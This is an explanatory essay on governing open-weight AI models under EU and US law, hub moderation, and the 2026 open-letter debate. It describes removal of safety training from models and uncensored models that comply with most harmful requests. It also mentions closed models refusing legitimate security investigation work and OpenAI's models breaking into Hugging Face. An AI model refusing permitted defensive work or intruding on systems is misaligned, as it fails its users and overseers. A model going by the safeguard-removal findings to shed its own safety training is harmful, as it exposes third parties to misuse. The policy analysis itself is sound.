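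Open-source models can be exempt from the two documentation duties and the requirement to appoint a representative. To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, under a license that lets anyone use, change and share the model without paying. The developer doesn't have to release the training data, which means many open-weight models that aren't strictly open source could qualify. Models under Meta's Llama license probably don't, because companies with more than 700 million users need Meta's permission.

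The exemption has two other limits. First, it doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models have to test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. Unless it does, the developer of a strong open model below the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3, has none of these duties.

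The second limit is that developers lose the exemption if they charge for commercial use or collect personal data in return for access, unless they use the data strictly for security, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. A developer that asks for people's names before letting them download a model can keep the list to trace misuse, but could lose the exemption if its sales team also uses it.

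Few developers on Hugging Face mention the AI Act in their documentation. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched the site's public repositories shortly after fines became possible. Only 1,394 of more than 4.2 million documentation pages (0.033%) referred to the Act in a relevant way. About four-fifths of those contained short statements about compliance or responsibility, and some put responsibility for compliance on users. One developer claimed that a model fell outside the rules because training it took fewer than 10²³ operations, but that threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not the Act.

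This doesn't show that most developers are breaking the law, because many of those pages describe datasets, demos or small models with no such duties. But Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some developers are wrongly relying on the open-source exemption. They cite earlier studies in which only 37.8% of models declared a license that software could read, and a model without a license can hardly qualify as open-source. The earlier studies also found documentation pages for fewer than half of models, but that figure is out of date, since Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found pages for 66%.

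Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A recall would achieve much less for an open model than for a closed one. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had no practical way to enforce the ban on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web. If the Commission ordered Moonshot AI to withdraw Kimi K3, the company could delete its own page, but anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep running it. A fine would also be hard to collect from a developer with no business in Europe.

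Regulators have trouble even knowing which models exceed the thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU nor the US has had an independent technical way to check the training compute developers report.

American states have set their thresholds higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. If the developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same revenue threshold, a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither law exempts open models or requires approval before release. The reporting deadlines will be less useful for open models, because developers can't see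 how people use copies on their own machines and may first learn of an incident from the news.

Three proposals in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would each let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, which would work better for open models than any later check because the developer still has the only copy. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but it could be hard to decide whether a developer is responsible for a copy that somebody else has altered. None of the three had become law by December 4.

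### Modifiers

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. For a model that took 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold is

2.9 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 ≈ 9.7 × 10²³ operations.

Fine-tuning this model on 1 billion tokens takes 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/5,000 of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the modifier would have to train it on about 5 trillion tokens, which would cost about $1.3 million at $2 per H100-hour. Even then, the modifier would only have to document the changes and the new training data.

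Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original model took. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the threshold is then one third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and one third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², if it doesn't. The second threshold is 29 times lower than the one in the example, so a modifier can face a stricter rule just because the original developer didn't disclose its compute. The example fine-tune would still use only about 1/175 of the compute needed to reach it.

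Compute is a poor guide to how much a modification affects safety. People can undo a model's safety training with very little computing, and doing so doesn't make them providers under the guidelines. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes an alternative from two academics, Hacker and Holweg, based on the kind of change. They would treat minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, but would count jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) and training on human feedback as substantial modifications. This would cover people who remove safety training, but a regulator would first have to find them, and many are anonymous.

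New EU product liability rules cover software and treat anyone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. They apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, and exempt open-source software supplied outside a business. An injured person could therefore probably sue a company that sells a service built on an altered model, but not a hobbyist who gave the altered model away.

### Hubs

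A hub can act against a model without knowing who made it. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, studied how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai (a site for image-generation models) had done this. They argue that models are harder to moderate than photos or posts because a model is also a tool. A moderator can judge a model by what the uploader intended, how people have used it, or what it could do, but uploaders can lie about their intentions, misuse mostly happens where the hub can't see it, and almost any capable model could do some harm.

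In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan to Hugging Face. He had fine-tuned an open model on posts from 4chan's notoriously hateful politics board, then used it to post there more than 30,000 times. Hugging Face had no policy for such cases. Its chief executive first suggested leaving the model up with more warnings but removing its browser demo. The staff blocked all downloads because they couldn't think of a license or an access rule that would limit the model to research.

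Hugging Face adopted a fuller policy in June 2023. It bans malware, sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and content that promotes weapons development, among other things. It also lets the company limit access to a model instead of removing it.

Hubs have four main tools, and Gorwa and Veale find weaknesses in all of them:

- **Gating** makes people log in, accept conditions or wait for approval before they download. Hubs didn't verify the contact details people gave, and one approved user can pass the files on. Meta initially restricted LLaMA to researchers, and it was soon on BitTorrent.
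- **Takedowns** remove the hub's copy. GitHub deleted versions of DeepNude, a program that generated fake nude images of women, in 2019, but copies were still on the site in 2023.
- **Scanning** works well for malware, but a scanner can't tell from the weights what a model will help people do. A hub could search descriptions for suspicious words, which would catch only people who describe their models honestly.
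- **License terms** forbid certain uses. The OpenRAIL licenses, which Hugging Face has promoted, rule out predicting criminality, for example. By January 2023, 9.8% of models on the site had one. The developer or the hub still has to find out about a violation, and it usually happens on someone else's computer.

Hubs can also use license terms as an excuse to remove content that isn't dangerous. In August 2023, Hugging Face took down a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice, citing the license of the underlying software, which banned political use. The company said the rights holder had requested the removal, and it is unclear whether the Chinese government was behind the request. GitHub had received similar requests from the Chinese authorities in 2021 and apparently refused to remove the files worldwide.

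EU platform law applies to Hugging Face, but lightly. Under the Digital Services Act, a host becomes liable for illegal content if it knows about a specific item and doesn't act quickly. The heaviest duties start at 45 million monthly users in the EU, far more than Hugging Face has. The AI Act doesn't treat a hub as a developer or a deployer. A hub might count as a distributor, but that would conflict with the protection hosts have until they know about a problem. Regulators can still order takedowns under the EU's general product safety rules.

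A well-documented complaint would make it harder for a hub to claim that it didn't know about the problem. Gorwa and Veale therefore propose a standard set of evidence that people could submit about what a model can do and how people have misused it. Complaints on Hugging Face are often much weaker. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions alleging violations of the AI Act. One user had opened ten of them, and other people had reported that user for spam in three of them.

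### What takedowns achieve

When Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, its users copied them to other sites. The news site 404 Media reported that July that users had moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. Civitai had already launched a private storage feature in 2024, advertising that people could keep access to models even after the site had deleted them.

Civitai's earlier rules allowed models of real people but banned sexual images of them. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt's *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) shows that these rules achieved little. It counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models for imitating identifiable people, most of them on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads in total.

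Language models with their safety training removed are also easy to find. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) identified more than 8,000 repositories of such models on Hugging Face. Many repositories hold different versions of the same model, so there are fewer than 8,000 distinct models. In tests on a sample, the altered models complied with 80% of harmful requests on average, compared with about 19% for unaltered ones. Researchers use these models to study how safety training works, so a hub that banned them all would hurt that research.

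The same study found that models uploaded by a small number of accounts received most of the downloads. A hub could therefore reduce casual access considerably by acting against a few uploaders, at least until somebody else posted the files. It could slow reposting by refusing exact copies of removed files and using lineage tests to catch altered ones. Someone determined to get a particular model would still find it. Whether takedowns are worth the trouble depends largely on how many people give up when a popular model disappears, which nobody seems to have measured.

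### Compute providers and deployers

People who can't run a large model at home have to rent hardware or use a hosting company. These companies could refuse to serve a dangerous model, but the law rarely requires them to. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing compute thresholds and finds that all attach duties to training and none to inference. Some cloud companies ban harmful uses in their terms of service, but a company that only rents out servers may not know which model a customer is running.

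A rule for hosts would work best on the largest models and would do nothing about a model that fits on a laptop. Kimi K3 needs about three eight-GPU servers, so most of its users depend on a host. If the big hosts stopped offering it, casual users would lose access, but a criminal group with enough money could still rent the servers and load the weights itself.

Deployers are easier to find, since they usually have customers and a registered business. Under the AI Act, people must be able to tell when they are talking to a chatbot, and generated text, images, audio and video must carry a mark that software can read. Most of the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices start on August 2, 2028, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system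 or substantially changes it becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a company building a high-risk system has to obtain documentation about the underlying model and allow for its known weaknesses. But the developer of an open model covered by the open-source exemption doesn't have to supply that documentation. The company would have to test the model itself, which a bank can afford more easily than a startup.

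None of this affects someone who uses a model privately, because the Act doesn't count personal use as deployment. Criminal law still applies to what that person does with the output.

### Safeguards that travel with the weights

Since nobody can control every copy, developers could try to make the copies themselves safer. A filter that checks a model's answers is usually a separate program, so anyone running the model can leave it out. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights, but people can reverse the change, as they did to make the altered models on Hugging Face. Developers could also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

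Moonshot used the third method for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%. Without the filter, the score would have risen by 57.5 points, so the filter took away

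9.5 ÷ 57.5 ≈ 17%

of the improvement. The released model is still far better at hacking than the one before it. This isn't very surprising, because much of hacking is ordinary programming and reasoning, and a developer can't remove those without ruining the model.

Filtering may work better for subjects that depend on specialized facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models performed much worse on that subject and about as well on everything else. They also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material. But that much training takes only about nine hours on an H100 and costs less than $20, so the protection comes mostly from the difficulty of collecting the right texts. The models could still use dangerous information included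 in the prompt.

### The open letter

Jensen Huang co-wrote the best-known defense of open models, an open letter dated July 24, 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. According to Tom's Hardware, the letter also came four days after reports that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models.

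About 25 companies signed the letter at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the total at 235 by August 2. AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon had joined by then, so most of the large American chipmakers had signed. OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic didn't sign.

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) mostly makes an economic case, but it also argues that openness improves safety. It says that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need equally good models, and that more people can examine an open model and find its flaws. Closed models, it argues, can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The letter admits that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to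 trace. It asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms".

Hugging Face's experience that same month supports the point about defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into the site, Anthropic's closed models refused much of the investigation work, and an open Chinese model did it instead. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also points out that the break-in didn't involve open weights. But OpenAI could shut down its prototype afterward. If the prototype had been open, thousands of people might have had copies.

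Anthropic published a reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days after the letter. Amodei opposes a ban on open models and doubts that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would help, since legitimate American businesses are rarely the ones that would use them for crime. He agrees that open models increase competition but disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help somebody make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says the tests would be effective only if China took part.

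Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic's customers include the US government. Nvidia sells more chips if more people run their own models.

On the evidence so far, the letter is more convincing about software than about biology. Open models help people find security flaws, which a company can fix within days of learning about them. Even in software, the comparison with open-source programs is imperfect. Nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code to see what it does, and a developer who finds a flaw in a released model can't make anyone install the corrected version.

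The weakest part of the letter is its request to wait for demonstrated harms. Waiting makes sense for a product that the maker can recall, but harm from an open model would appear only after the last chance to prevent it. That is a good reason to test the most capable models before release. Amodei's proposal would exempt small models, so it is more compatible with the letter than the public argument suggests.

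### What a chipmaker would do with the hub

If Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face goes through, the hub will have much more money for the safety work that Huang offered help with. Suppose that a basic safety test takes 10 H100-hours per model. Testing the 44,000 or so repositories that account for nearly all downloads would cost

44,000 × 10 × $2 = $880,000,

which Nvidia takes in about every minute. Large models would cost more and people upload new ones constantly, but computing power wouldn't be the obstacle. Hugging Face would mainly need staff to design the tests and decide what to do about the results.

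The hub could also help developers follow the law. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest an automatic check, similar to GitHub's security warnings, that would alert developers when the AI Act requires documentation and give them a template. This would cost little and wouldn't require Nvidia to remove anything.

Nvidia would have the most reason to resist requirements to remove models. It has promised to host models "from every model builder" and lobbies for light regulation. In the week that Nvidia announced the purchase, Huang attended a summit where AI companies persuaded representatives of G20 countries to support a light-touch framework, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Raises Bet on Open-Source AI With $13B Hugging Face Deal*. Popular open models also help Nvidia sell chips. If it removed a DeepSeek or Qwen model for safety reasons, people would suspect it of favoring its own Nemotron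 models. An outside body that set the criteria and heard appeals would make such decisions easier to defend.

Nvidia might also give in too easily to government pressure. It needs the US government's permission to export its best chips, so an official who wanted Chinese models off Hugging Face would have more leverage over Nvidia than over an independent company. Such a removal might have little to do with safety. Hugging Face could make such pressure visible by publishing every government request in full, as GitHub does.
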